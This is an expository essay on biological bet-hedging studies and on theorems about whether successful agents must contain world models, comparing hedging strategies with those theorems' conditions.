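Fruit flies of the same strain, raised in the same conditions, differ in where they like to rest. Kain, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila*, put each fly in a tube lit at one end and shaded at the other. Every ten minutes they shook the flies into motion, let them settle and photographed them, 24 times in all. If every fly had a 50 percent chance of choosing the light each time, about 98 percent would have settled there between 7 and 17 times. The flies varied more than chance could explain, with some strongly preferring the light and others the shade. They also differed in their preferred position along a strip whose temperature ranged from 18 to 30°C.

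All these flies descended from a single mated female caught in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and they didn't pass their individual preferences on to their offspring. Kain and colleagues also argue that the preferences weren't a response to present conditions, because flies raised and tested in nearly identical surroundings should then have behaved alike.

To find out whether this variation could be useful, they simulated a breeding season using local weather records. A fly that rests in the sun is warmer, so it develops faster and dies sooner. In one version of the model, each fly inherited its mother's preference. Cool spring weather favored flies that seek warmth, and the population shifted toward them just before summer made that preference harmful. In the other version, each fly received a random preference from the measured range. Flies with random preferences generally did better, especially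 in seasons with typical average temperatures or large temperature swings. In seasons that were warm or cold throughout, inherited preferences did better because the population kept shifting in a useful direction. In the model, climate change would make inheritance the better strategy in about a hundred years.

The flies have a trait that could be a hedge, and they live where the weather varies, which meets the first two grades. Kain and colleagues showed the advantage only in a simulation and didn't measure how well flies with different preferences survive outdoors. They also compared random preferences only with inherited ones, not with a population in which every fly has the same moderate preference.

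If the variation is a hedge, flies from less predictable climates should vary more. Krams, Krama and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*, using the offspring of wild flies from Finland and Kenya. Each fly made 40 choices between a lit and a dark arm of a small maze. To score variability, the researchers divided how far individuals deviated from the typical fly by the deviation that chance alone would produce if all flies had the same preference, then took the base-2 logarithm. A score of 0 would mean no real differences between flies, and 1 would mean twice the variation expected by chance.

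The Finnish flies scored 0.72 and the Kenyan flies 0.38, or about 65 and 30 percent more variation than chance would produce. The difference depended partly on serotonin, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal each other. Food containing a serotonin precursor lowered the Finnish score to 0.53, while a drug that blocks serotonin production raised the Kenyan score to 0.64. Natural selection could therefore adjust the amount of variation by changing how much serotonin the brain makes.

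Krams and colleagues place their evidence in the first three of Simons's grades. But the evidence for the third comes from a single comparison between Finland and Kenya, which differ in temperature, day length and food as well as in predictability. The tested flies also came from many wild parents, so some of the variation could be genetic. Krams and colleagues cite earlier work showing that genetic differences probably don't explain such variation within laboratory strains, but wild populations are more genetically diverse.

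### Preferences that change during life

A fly's habits can also change without apparent cause. Maloney, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, tracked 252 flies for up to 30 days as they walked in small circular arenas. Individual flies tend to circle more in one direction than the other, and this bias shifted over hours and days.

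Maloney and colleagues then tested ten genetic lines in a maze shaped like a Y, three times a week for three weeks, and recorded how often each fly turned right. They described a fly's bias *b* on successive days with a model of the form

b(next day) = φ b(today) + random step

where φ measures how well the bias persists. The model separates the differences between flies at the start of adult life, which they call bet-hedging, from the size of the daily random steps, which they call drift. The lines differed in both, and those with large initial differences weren't always the ones that drifted most. Different genes may therefore control the two, which would let them evolve separately.

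Serotonin had a different effect here than in the Finnish and Kenyan flies. When adult flies ate either the precursor or the blocking drug, their biases drifted more, but the initial differences stayed about the same. Flies with a mutation in a gene for making serotonin showed no clear change in drift or in the initial differences, although their biases were less consistent from day to day. Krams and colleagues studied another behavior and gave the drugs during development, so the results don't directly conflict. But they don't support a simple rule that less serotonin means more hedging.

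In the simplest model, flies do best when their behavior drifts at the same rate as the environment changes, much like the switching microbes. Maloney and colleagues also simulated environments that vary continuously. When changes were small or very fast, flies did best with no variation, because conditions averaged out. Larger and slower changes favored variation. Drift did better when conditions fluctuated within a lifetime, while initial differences did better when conditions changed more slowly. Drift was more useful when flies took longer to mature, since a fly stuck with an unsuitable preference might die before it could reproduce.

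Some real environmental records fluctuate in ways that would favor drift in this model. But the experiments used turning direction only as a convenient trait and didn't test whether turning left or right affects survival, so they identify a candidate for bet-hedging, which is the first grade of evidence. The results also complicate other studies of behavior, because an experimenter who tests each fly only once can't tell lasting differences between flies from temporary ones.

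### Randomness within and between generations

Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues (2025) compared predictable and unpredictable conditions directly in *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*. They kept nine populations of fruit flies for 11 generations, three under each of three temperature regimes. The first regime was a constant 27 degrees. In the second, the temperature rose and fell between 21 and 33 degrees in the same eight steps every day. The third used the same eight steps in a random order, which changed every week.

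They tested some flies straight from these regimes and others after two generations at a constant 27 degrees, which removes most effects of the parents' surroundings but leaves the genetic changes. Flies from the predictable regime had evolved better survival, but this showed only after the two constant generations. Flies from the random regime survived less well when tested directly and laid fewer eggs after the two generations.

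Vinton and colleagues had suggested that random temperatures might favor bet-hedging. The lower egg production could reflect a conservative hedge, but only if it also made success steadier across generations. The flies had little to gain from such a hedge, because each two-week generation went through all eight temperatures every day, so no generation as a whole was hot or cold. The order of the temperatures was hard to anticipate, but its effects on each fly averaged out over its life. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how predictability affects plasticity and endurance than of hedging.

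Lee studied how the timing of a stress affects survival and reproduction in the water flea *Daphnia magna*, but this experiment did not test bet-hedging either. All the animals received six hours of ultraviolet light a day, either in one block or in 15-minute bursts on changing schedules. Under the irregular light, the first generation matured later, at 10.2 days instead of 8.1. In the next generation, animals under irregular light survived better and had more offspring, but only one of the three genetic lines reproduced enough for a proper comparison. A test of bet-hedging would have to expose whole generations to good or bad conditions, as the microbe experiments did.

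### Variation without a known purpose

Annual killifish live in pools that dry up every year. The adults die, and the next generation survives as eggs buried in the mud, some of which develop at once while others stay dormant for months. If a pool fills only partly and dries again, all the fish that have hatched may die, so uneven development seems to be a hedge. If it is, species from places with less predictable rain should have eggs that vary more in when they develop.

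Rowiński, Sowersby and colleagues (2021), in *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability*, tested this with seven species from Africa and the Americas. They incubated eggs at 21, 23 and 25 degrees and checked every week for pigmented eyes, which appear after the main period of dormancy. They measured rainfall variability as the standard deviation between years at the start of the rainy season, as a percentage of the mean. The species differed substantially in how variable their development was, but these differences were not clearly related to rainfall variability.

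This negative result at the third grade is not conclusive. Only 614 of 2,567 eggs survived until their eyes were pigmented. Rainfall variability was between 27 and 78 percent for six of the species and 258 percent for the seventh, so one species could strongly influence any trend. The analysis also excluded 21 embryos that hadn't developed eyes by the end of the experiment. Rowiński and colleagues consider this unlikely to matter, but a hedging fish would be expected to produce very slow eggs. They also suggest that other features of the pools may affect the best strategy. Still, someone who had studied only one of these species could have taken its variable eggs for a hedge.

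Variation among the offspring of one parent can have several explanations, and *Playing smart vs. playing safe* (Simons 2014) lists three for seeds. The variation may be noise, because the plant controls germination imperfectly. It may be a response to cues, including differences in the surroundings too small for an observer to notice. Or natural selection may have favored it because it spreads risk. These explanations can overlap. A plant can respond to a cue and still hedge against the cue's errors, and selection can preserve variation that began as noise.

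Simons studied *Lobelia inflata*, a North American herb that always fertilizes itself, so the seeds of one plant are genetically very similar. Even at a constant temperature, they germinate at very different times. He placed 3,400 seeds from five populations along a metal plate that ranged from 5 to 29 degrees. If plants divide their variation between responding to cues and spreading risk, those that respond more strongly to temperature should spread their germination less over time. Simons found a significant correlation of this kind only after adjusting for the total fraction of seeds that germinated. This result suggests a trade-off between the two strategies, but he didn't test whether either one helped the plants.

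### Looking for hidden cues

Researchers can look for an unrecognized cue by varying the likely ones and seeing whether the unexplained variation disappears. Adondakis and Venable did this with the desert annuals in *Dormancy and Germination in a Guild of Sonoran Desert Annuals*, described earlier, and usually fewer than half the seeds germinated, whatever the conditions. The dormant seeds were therefore probably not just waiting for a different temperature or season. The experiment can't exclude every cue, because seeds may also differ in what they experienced on the parent plant.

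In other cases, researchers have found the cause of the variation, and it has no obvious connection to the danger ahead. *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* describes genetically identical yeast cells that contain different amounts of a protein associated with heat resistance, with older cells tending to contain more. A cell's age doesn't predict a sudden heat shock, so a population of mixed ages is prepared for one without any cell sensing it coming. A hedge can therefore have a regular, identifiable cause, as long as that cause carries no information about which type will succeed.

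The same paper sets out criteria on which microbiologists generally agree. An experimenter has to find the variation in genetically identical cells and show that lineages can switch back and forth between the types. The environmental changes also have to be unpredictable, and the burden of a system for sensing and responding to them would plausibly have to outweigh its benefit. That last requirement is hard to meet because it means estimating the value of a sensor the organism doesn't have.

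Greater duckweed shows that bet-hedging can be hard to distinguish from responding to a cue. This small floating plant reproduces by budding, and for the winter it makes starchy buds called turions that sink to the bottom of the pond. A plant that makes turions too early loses time to multiply, and one that makes them too late may die when the surface freezes. The date of freezing is unpredictable, and plants in the same pond can make turions a few months apart.

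Mejbel and Simons (2018), in *Aberrant clones*, grew 560 plants from a single turion at seven temperatures between 12 and 18 degrees. As expected, temperature affected when the plants made turions. Birth order did too, with their mother's later offspring making turions earlier. To check that this wasn't an effect of time spent in the apparatus, they repeated the experiment with the birth orders introduced in reverse, and the result held.

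Much of what looks like random variation in a pond could therefore come from birth order, though Mejbel and Simons say that their study is not a direct test of hedging. Whether birth order acts as a hedge depends on how the mix of early- and late-born plants in the pond changes over the season. In the first run of the experiment, a mother's ninth daughter entered the apparatus about a month after her first daughter. If late-born plants become more common as winter approaches, birth order roughly indicates the date, and a plant that responds to it is using a cue. If early- and late-born plants are equally common throughout the season, birth order carries no information about the date and only spreads the clone's risk.

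## What the world-model theorems assume and prove

A plant that hedges and one that follows a cue can have the same record of success, so biologists need experiments to tell them apart. Yet according to several theorems, a system's success alone can imply something about its internal structure. These theorems differ in the kind of success they require and in how they define a model.

### The Good Regulator Theorem

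Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, said they had proved that any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" has the same structure as the system it regulates. In their setup, the regulator responds to the system's state, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, meaning that it varies as little as possible.

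Suppose each day is dry or wet, and a controller either waters a garden bed or doesn't. If it waters on dry days only, the bed is equally moist every day, so the outcome has zero entropy.

Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. If it always chose the response that led to the more common of the two outcomes, the outcomes would vary less, so it can't be one of the best regulators. A best regulator may still alternate between responses that lead to the same outcome, but a simpler one would keep to one of them. The simplest of the best regulators therefore gives a fixed response to each state, and Conant and Ashby count this as a model of the system.

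The flaw is that the fixed response to each state can be the same for every state. If a glass roof shields the bed from the weather, a controller that waters every day keeps the bed's moisture constant. This controller is a model by the theorem's definition, although it would do the same thing in any weather. Never watering is also perfect regulation by this measure, because the bed is always dry. A "good" regulator in this theorem makes outcomes regular, whether or not they are desirable, a point made in a comment on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*.

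Wentworth wrote *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* because the original theorem doesn't require a regulator to reconstruct the values of a system's variables, which is what people usually try to do when they model a system. In Wentworth's version, the regulator makes its observations before it learns which of many objectives it must pursue, and in between it can keep only a summary of what it saw. If the objectives are varied enough, the smallest summary that allows the best response to each contains the probability of every state of the system, given the observations. This is much closer to what people mean by a model, but the result covers only regulators that perform perfectly and store nothing unnecessary.

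Other extensions of the original theorem require less of the regulator's memory. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows chance to affect the outcome. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) measures regulation by how much the regulator shortens the shortest program that could produce the system's output. It notes that a short program for the output doesn't in general prove that the regulator and the world share information, so it uses a probabilistic argument instead.

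### Success under causal changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describe their result as a more precise, causal version of the Good Regulator Theorem. Their result assumes that an agent does well under many changes to its environment.

The environment is a causal network. It consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on some of the variables. Someone may intervene on any variable by fixing its value, shifting it or reversing it, or may use a mixture, which chooses at random among several interventions with known odds. The agent learns which intervention or mixture is in force, then chooses its policy. Regret is the expected utility the agent loses compared with the best policy for that intervention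 or mixture.

Richens and Everitt make two further assumptions. The first is that the decision does not affect the variables that determine utility, which excludes tasks where an agent acts on its surroundings to reach a goal. They expect the theorems can be extended to such tasks. The second is that the best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, since otherwise a single policy would be best under every change.

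If an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of interventions, its policies determine every arrow and probability in the network of variables that affect utility, directly or indirectly. If the agent has small regret, its policies determine an approximate network. The errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and the weakest arrows may be undetectable. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, as when a variable affects how much utility fluctuates but never its average.

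The proof works by finding the mixture of interventions at which the agent's best decision switches. For example, a gardener decides each evening whether to cover the lettuce. Covering it always reduces growth by 1 unit, and a frost reduces growth by 4 units if the lettuce is uncovered. The gardener should therefore cover it whenever the chance of frost is above 25 percent.

An observer who sees only these decisions can work out how likely frost is under a clear sky. Tell the gardener that someone will cause a frost with probability *q* and will otherwise clear the sky. If a clear sky brings frost with probability *a*, the total chance of frost is

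q + (1 − q)a

The observer raises *q* from zero until the gardener starts to cover the lettuce, which happens when the total chance of frost reaches 25 percent. If this happens at *q* = 1/6, then *a* is 10 percent. If the gardener covers the lettuce even at *q* = 0, the observer can mix in nights on which someone prevents frost. Repeating the procedure with a cloudy sky shows whether the sky affects frost. The general proof applies this method to the causes of utility, then to the causes of those causes, until it has covered the whole network.

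Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. An agent with an approximately correct causal network can calculate a low-regret policy for any of these interventions, even if its utility function changes.

*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an essay from a fellowship program run by Altair, objects that the agent in the theorem is told about changes, while real agents have to discover them through senses that are themselves part of the world. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one. If an agent can adapt without being told about a change, it could also be told and ignore the information, and the theorem would still apply.

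This reply is correct, but it applies to few real agents. The theorem compares an agent with the best policy for the change actually in force, and an agent with no sign of the change will usually do much worse than that policy. A gardener who hears nothing about the sky or the frost has to make the same decision every evening, and that decision will be wrong for some mixtures.

The essay's other objection is that the result concerns only behavior. An observer can reconstruct the causal network by questioning the agent, but this doesn't show that the agent uses such a network to make decisions.

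### Success at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment the same and vary the goal. The environment has a finite number of states. In each state, every action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, called a transition probability. The agent sees the state exactly, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

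A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state next or reaching it eventually, and its depth *n* is the number of subgoals. A goal can also include alternative sequences, in which case completing any one of them counts as success. The agent's policy is deterministic, so the agent always chooses the same action given the same goal and history. Regret is the fraction by which the agent's probability of success falls short of the best possible probability, and it must be at most δ for every goal up to depth *n*.

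The theorem states that such a policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a depth of 101, a regret of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most about 0.075. For any regret below 1, the bound shrinks as goals get deeper. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must contain an equally accurate estimate if it maintains that performance up to a depth of 901.

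Rare events are an exception. If the true probability is 0.01, the error bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, so the estimate could be zero. An agent can therefore meet the condition and still contain no information about some unlikely events.

The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two incompatible predictions. Suppose a robot stands near a door with an unreliable button, and we want to know how often pressing the button opens the door. We ask the robot to raise one hand and then press the button 50 times. It succeeds if it raised its left hand and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it raised its right hand and the door opens more than *k* times. The goal has depth 101, with one subgoal for raising a hand and two for each press (reaching and pressing the button, and the result).

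The robot can't influence how often the door opens. It can always get back to the button eventually, and the goal has no deadline, so its chance of success depends only on which count it chose at the start. If the door opens half the time, the chance that it opens more than 24 times is 56 percent, and the chance that it opens more than 25 times is 44 percent. The best robot therefore raises its right hand when *k* is 24 and its left hand when *k* is 25. The observer raises *k* from zero, sees the robot switch hands at 25, and estimates the probability as 25/50.

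A robot with a regret of 0.1 may choose the less likely count, but only if that choice is at least 90 percent as likely to succeed as the better one. That is not the case at 24 or 25, so this robot also has to switch at exactly 25, and the estimate is much better than the bound guarantees. With a regret of 0.5, the switch could come anywhere from 23 to 27. The proof needs only one such goal for each value of *k*, so the agent doesn't have to succeed at every goal of that depth.

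Older representation theorems, such as Savage's, show that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if it had beliefs. Those beliefs can be false, and Richens and colleagues note that one can even attribute beliefs to an agent that acts at random. Their own theorem shows how to recover the environment's actual transition probabilities from the agent's policy, so the policy must reflect how the environment works. Neither this theorem nor the causal theorem shows that the agent uses this information to plan.

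It also requires less knowledge than the causal theorem does. Suppose a state records whether there is frost and whether the sky is clear. The transition probabilities describe how these change from one moment to the next, and a planner who knows them can pursue any goal. But they generally don't show whether, within a single moment, the sky affects the frost or the frost affects the sky, which an agent must know to cope with interventions on either variable. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

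### Agents that look one step ahead

The error bound is useless at a depth of one, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other argument could give a useful one. They define a myopic agent as one whose goals must all be achieved immediately after its first action. Even an optimal myopic agent's policy places no limit on any transition probability.

The proof uses an environment in which the action makes no difference to what happens next. Every action is then optimal for every immediate goal, so any policy is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. An observer who sees an optimal myopic policy can't rule out such an environment, and so can't rule out any probability from 0 to 1 for a given transition.

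A myopic policy can still contain comparisons between actions. If one button opens a door more often than another, an optimal myopic robot whose goal is to open the door has to press the better one. Its choice is the same whether the two buttons work 90 and 80 percent of the time or 2 and 1 percent. For deeper goals, the robot has to weigh different combinations of events against each other, which requires the probabilities themselves.

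### Agents that randomize

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose their actions partly at random. The robot might now raise its left hand 70 percent of the time, so the observer looks for the value of *k* at which the robot starts to favor its left hand.

This works only if regret is below one half. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose a hand picks the likelier count half the time for every *k*, so its regret on these goals is never more than 0.5. Yet its behavior contains no information about the door. Below one half, the robot has to favor the better choice whenever the difference in probability is large enough. If there are *m* attempts, which corresponds to a depth of 2m + 1, the error is at most

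√(2P(1 − P)L / m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m

where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)). As regret approaches one half, L grows without limit. For a true probability of 0.5, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Regret | Depth | Largest error, deterministic agent | Largest error, randomizing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 | 0.121 |
| 0.1 | 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| 0.4 | 101 | 0.091 | 0.178 |
| 0.4 | 1,001 | 0.029 | 0.047 |
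| 0.9 | 101 | 0.224 | No bound |
| 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.071 | No bound |

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. Written out in full, the goal about 50 presses lists every possible sequence of openings and failures, about a quadrillion alternatives. Cifuentes's goals have only two, a run of openings and a run of failures. Suppose an optimal robot would rather aim for seven failures in a row than for one opening, but would rather aim for one opening than for eight failures in a row. The door must then open on about 19 to 20 percent of presses. As depth increases, the error of this method shrinks faster than the original bound.

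### Agents that can't see the state

Cifuentes's theorem also covers agents that receive only observations, which may be noisy or uninformative, and it holds even if every state looks the same. But the goals in the theorem concern the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has.

The robot would then be unable to see the door, the button or the result of a press. It would still have to raise the hand that corresponds to the more likely count, but could then act at random. With no deadline, it would eventually reach the button and press it as often as the goal requires, and no other policy would have a better chance of success. The robot would therefore use the knowledge that the theorem demands only to choose its first action.

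Cifuentes calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive" and describes its limits. If goals concern what the agent observes, an agent for which everything looks the same can be optimal without any knowledge of the environment. It is an open question which transition probabilities one can recover when observations are partly informative. A penalty for taking a long time might also invalidate the proof, since acting at random would no longer be optimal.

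### Average success and informative tests

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the performance requirement. The earlier theorems assume a limit on regret for every goal in some class, so one complete failure violates the assumption. Nayebi assumes a limit only on the average regret over a collection of tests, and also allows agents to randomize.

The argument treats each test as a bet on whether some event will happen. If *m* is the distance between the event's probability and one half, and *w* is the probability that the agent chooses the worse side of the bet, then

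regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

An agent that always bets against an event with an 80 percent chance wins 20 percent of the time instead of 80, so its regret is 0.75. An agent that always bets against an event with a 51 percent chance has a regret of only about 0.04. Low regret is therefore strong evidence of how the agent bets when the odds are clear, but almost no evidence of how it bets when they are nearly even. If every test has odds of 80 to 20 or clearer and the average regret is 0.03, the agent chooses the worse side at most 4 percent of the time.

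When the agent sees the true state, Nayebi bounds the average error of the estimated transition probabilities. This bound can't fall below the average regret, because an agent that does well on average may still be badly wrong about a few transitions. So unlike the earlier bounds, it doesn't shrink to zero as goals get deeper.

When the agent sees only observations, a test is a fixed series of actions and a possible result, such as "open the valve twice, and the probe will read wet". The agent bets for or against that result, and the environment then runs the actions. For the conclusion to be informative, the tests must include a substantial share whose result is clearly likely and a substantial share whose result is clearly unlikely. Otherwise, a constant policy can do well. If it rains on one day in fifty, an agent that always bets on a dry day has an average regret of at most 2 percent,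 even compared with a perfect forecaster. Nayebi notes that the Good Regulator Theorem has the same problem.

### What an agent has to remember

Nayebi's memory theorem concerns situations that look the same but call for opposite bets. Suppose a robot turns left or right into one of two identical-looking corridors. After a left turn, walking straight ahead leads to a charger 80 percent of the time, and after a right turn only 20 percent of the time. A robot whose memory doesn't record the turn has to bet the same way in both corridors. Whether it bets on the charger, against it or at random, it wins half its bets on average, when it could have won 80 percent. Its regret is the shortfall as a fraction of that best rate, (0.8 − 0.5)/0.8 = 0.375.

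If a tenth of the evaluation consists of such cases, the robot's average regret is at least 0.0375, however well it does on everything else. A robot with lower average regret must distinguish at least some of these cases in its memory. In general, the theorem rules out any memory that merges too many pairs of histories whose correct bets are clearly opposed.

This result constrains the inside of an agent more than a result about its policy alone does, because it limits what the agent's memory can leave out. But the required memory may be small. The robot in the corridors needs only one bit, and that bit can control the bet directly without any calculation of where each corridor leads. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations that the tests never treat differently.

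### Why fair bets are not enough

To predict its observations fully, an agent would need the probability of every test's result, given what it has observed so far. Nayebi calls this list of probabilities the predictive state and proves that fair bets alone can't identify it, even if the agent is optimal.

Suppose a screen will show either only zeros or only ones, and the agent can't affect which. The chance of zeros is 60 percent in one environment and 90 percent in another. In both, the best side of any even-odds bet is the one that wins if the screen shows zeros. An agent that knows only that zeros are more likely than ones can therefore bet optimally in both.

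Bets at several thresholds solve this problem. The agent now chooses between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a stated chance of winning. If the tickets have chances of 5, 15, 25 percent and so on up to 95, an optimal agent in the first environment prefers the bet on zeros to six of the ten tickets, and in the second it prefers the bet to nine. The share of tickets that the agent turns down is the estimate of the probability. With *K* evenly spaced tickets and an average regret of δ, the average squared error is at most

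2δ + 1/(4K²)

With ten tickets and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises that bound to 0.15. With a single ticket at 50 percent, the choice shows only whether the probability is above or below one half. The goals about the door avoid this problem because varying *k* changes the odds of the two alternatives, so the observer can find the value of *k* at which they are equally likely.

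Even a complete set of transition probabilities doesn't always determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a robot can press either of two buttons, and each opens a door half the time. A hidden coin toss may decide whether both buttons work or neither does, or it may decide which one of the two works. The robot has the same chance of success in both cases. But if it presses one button and the door opens, the other would also have opened the door in the first case and wouldn't have in the second. Nayebi uses a construction of this kind to prove that success on these goals doesn't in general reveal what a different action would have done.

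### Cycles in a finite machine

Apart from the memory theorem, the modern results treat the agent as a black box, so they can't distinguish a planner from an enormous table of answers. Another theorem does exclude certain tables. It assumes that the policy runs on a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine reads a description of its goal, starting point and history one symbol at a time, updating its state after each symbol, and its final state determines its action.

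In any single finite environment, a large enough lookup table can come as close as one likes to the best possible performance. The theorem therefore uses an infinite sequence of environments, each containing the previous one and all its goals. In each environment, a policy's probabilities of success are summed over all goals and starting points, and the theorem concerns how fast this sum grows along the sequence.

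A lookup table with a default lists actions for a finite number of inputs and gives one default action for all others. For all but a finite number of goals and starting points, the policy does the same as a constant policy that always takes the default action, so its total success can't grow faster in the long run than that policy's. A policy whose success grows faster than that of every constant policy therefore can't be a lookup table with a default.

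Such a policy must give at least two different actions in response to infinitely many inputs each. If only one action had infinitely many inputs, the policy could be written as a default action with a finite table of exceptions. A finite-state machine can reach the same action from infinitely many inputs only by going around a cycle of states. The machine must therefore contain at least two cycles, one for each action. The proof counts these as distinct because they belong to different actions, but they can follow the same loop. For example, a machine could alternate between two states as it reads, then turn left if the input had an even number of symbols and right if it had an odd number.

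The condition on growth is harder to meet than it may seem. If always turning left achieves a tenth of the goals in every environment, a perfect policy can achieve at most ten times as many. The two totals then grow at the same rate, so the theorem doesn't apply.

When the result does apply, it establishes very little structure. Even a constant policy has one cycle, because a machine with a single state returns to that state after every symbol. A machine has two cycles if it turns left when its goal begins with one symbol, turns right when the goal begins with another, and ignores everything else. Such a machine stores one bit and cannot predict what either turn will lead to.

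## How hedging and open-loop strategies stand to the theorems' conditions

A seed bank keeps a lineage alive through wet and dry years without a forecast, and a gripper can align a part without sensing it. If strategies like these met the conditions of the world-model theorems and still held no information about their surroundings, the theorems would be false. The theorems were not written with seed banks in mind, so the comparison has to be inferred from their definitions.

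### Survival and regret

The theorems require low regret, which means doing nearly as well as the best possible policy, whereas we would normally say that a lineage succeeds if it survives. The blind seeds in the earlier example multiply by 1.92 a year, while seeds with a perfect forecast would multiply by 3.64. If the two lineages started at the same size, the one with the forecast would be about 600 times larger after six good years and four bad ones.

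That comparison is hard on the seeds, since in the example nothing they sense predicts the coming year. Richens and Everitt compare an agent with the best policy that uses the same observations. By that standard, germinating 56.5 percent of seeds involves no regret where six years in ten are good, but it does in other deserts. The table gives yearly growth factors for three deserts with the same yields and seed survival:

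| Share of good years | 56.5% germinate | Best fixed fraction | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.09 | 1.18 (35% germinate) | 2.20 |
| 60% | 1.92 | 1.92 (56.5% germinate) | 3.64 |
| 90% | 4.51 | 5.66 (89% germinate) | 7.77 |

If 56.5 percent of its seeds germinate each year, the lineage grows wherever more than about 37 percent of years are good, so it counts as robust if growth is the only criterion. But in the wettest of the three deserts, its yearly growth factor is a fifth lower than that of a blind lineage that germinates the best fraction for that desert. After twenty years, the blind lineage with the best fraction would be about 90 times larger.

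If survival itself were the goal, the blind lineage would have almost no regret. A bank of a million seeds is almost certain to last a century where six years in ten are good, and so is a lineage with a forecast. But survival is a single, easy goal, and the theorems require many goals or many changes of environment.

### Averages and multiplication

The theorems score an agent by its average result. Nayebi considers an agent that chooses between two branches, left and right, which succeed with probabilities *L* and *R*. If it chooses left with probability *q*, its chance of success is

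qL + (1 − q)R

This is a weighted average of *L* and *R*, so mixing can never do better than always choosing the better branch.

The best hedging policy for the lineage does poorly for each seed by this kind of score, because a seed that follows it leaves 38 percent fewer offspring on average than one that always germinates.

A plant lineage's long-term growth depends on the average logarithm of its yearly growth factor, which combines the seeds that germinated with those that didn't. Because the seeds are combined before the logarithm is taken, a lineage that germinates only some of its seeds each year can grow faster than one that germinates all or none.

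The theorems could still apply to hedgers despite this difference in scoring. We can treat the whole mixture as one action, such as "germinate 56.5 percent", whose utility is the logarithm of that year's growth factor. Richens and Everitt allow any real-valued utility, and their setup could cover a lineage that chose among a finite number of fractions, such as whole percentages. If the lineage chose the best fraction for each announced climate, its choices would reveal the odds of a good year. The desert annuals' hedge doesn't reveal these odds, because the fraction stays the same.

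A robot could also hedge separately for each goal. In the earlier door test, a robot raises its left hand to bet that a door will open at most *k* times in 50 presses, and its right hand to bet that it will open more often. Like Kelly's gambler, the robot could choose each hand with a probability equal to that hand's chance of success. If the chances are 80 and 20 percent, it succeeds 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, of the time. Its regret is then 15 percent, and on bets of this kind the regret never exceeds about 17 percent.

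That is low enough for Cifuentes's theorem on randomizing agents to apply, and this robot does contain the door's probability. Nayebi's method recovers it by adding up the robot's probabilities of raising its right hand for every *k* from 0 to 50, subtracting one half, and dividing by 50. If the door opens half the time, the result is 0.49. A robot can hedge in fixed proportions without any information about the door, but it needs the door's probability to hedge in the right proportions for every goal.

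Randomness can improve an agent's average result when the same rule governs several choices. In an example from Cifuentes, two states look identical, but reaching a third requires one action in the first state and a different action in the second. An agent without memory never reaches the third state if it always takes the same action in both, but it eventually does if it acts at random. The either-or goals in the theorems' proofs avoid this complication because the agent commits to a branch with its first action.

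### The coin-flipper

An agent that chooses between two branches by tossing a fair coin has no model of anything, but its regret never exceeds one half, which is why Cifuentes's theorem requires regret below one half.

A stricter limit on average regret excludes the coin-flipper only if one branch is clearly better than the other in some tests. When the right branch succeeds 90 percent of the time and the wrong one 10 percent, the coin-flipper succeeds half the time, so its regret is (0.9 − 0.5)/0.9, or 44 percent. When the chances are 55 and 45 percent, its regret is only 9 percent. If the chances in every test were closer than about 52.6 and 47.4 percent, the coin-flipper would pass a 5 percent limit.

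Cifuentes notes that the theorem needs regret below one half only because its proof uses goals with two branches. If a goal had ten branches, only one of which could succeed, an agent that chose at random would have a regret of 90 percent. Goals with more branches might therefore exclude random agents even at higher levels of regret, though showing this would require a new proof.

Richens and colleagues can allow any regret below 1 because they assume a deterministic agent, which can't hedge by choosing at random. Suppose someone tosses a coin once for each goal and permanently fixes the agent's choices to match the results. If the door opens half the time and the agent is allowed a regret of 0.9, its choice need only be a tenth as likely to succeed as the better one. The agent still has to raise its right hand for every *k* from 0 to 19 and its left hand for every *k* from 30 to 49. The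 coin would have to land the right way 40 times in a row, which happens about once in a trillion attempts.

### Announced and unannounced changes

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, a robust agent learns of each change to its environment and responds with a suitable policy. A hedger is robust in nearly the opposite sense, because it keeps the same policy whatever happens. If the share of good years rose from 60 to 90 percent, an agent robust in the theorem's sense would raise its germination fraction from 56.5 to 89 percent, while the blind lineage would leave its fraction unchanged.

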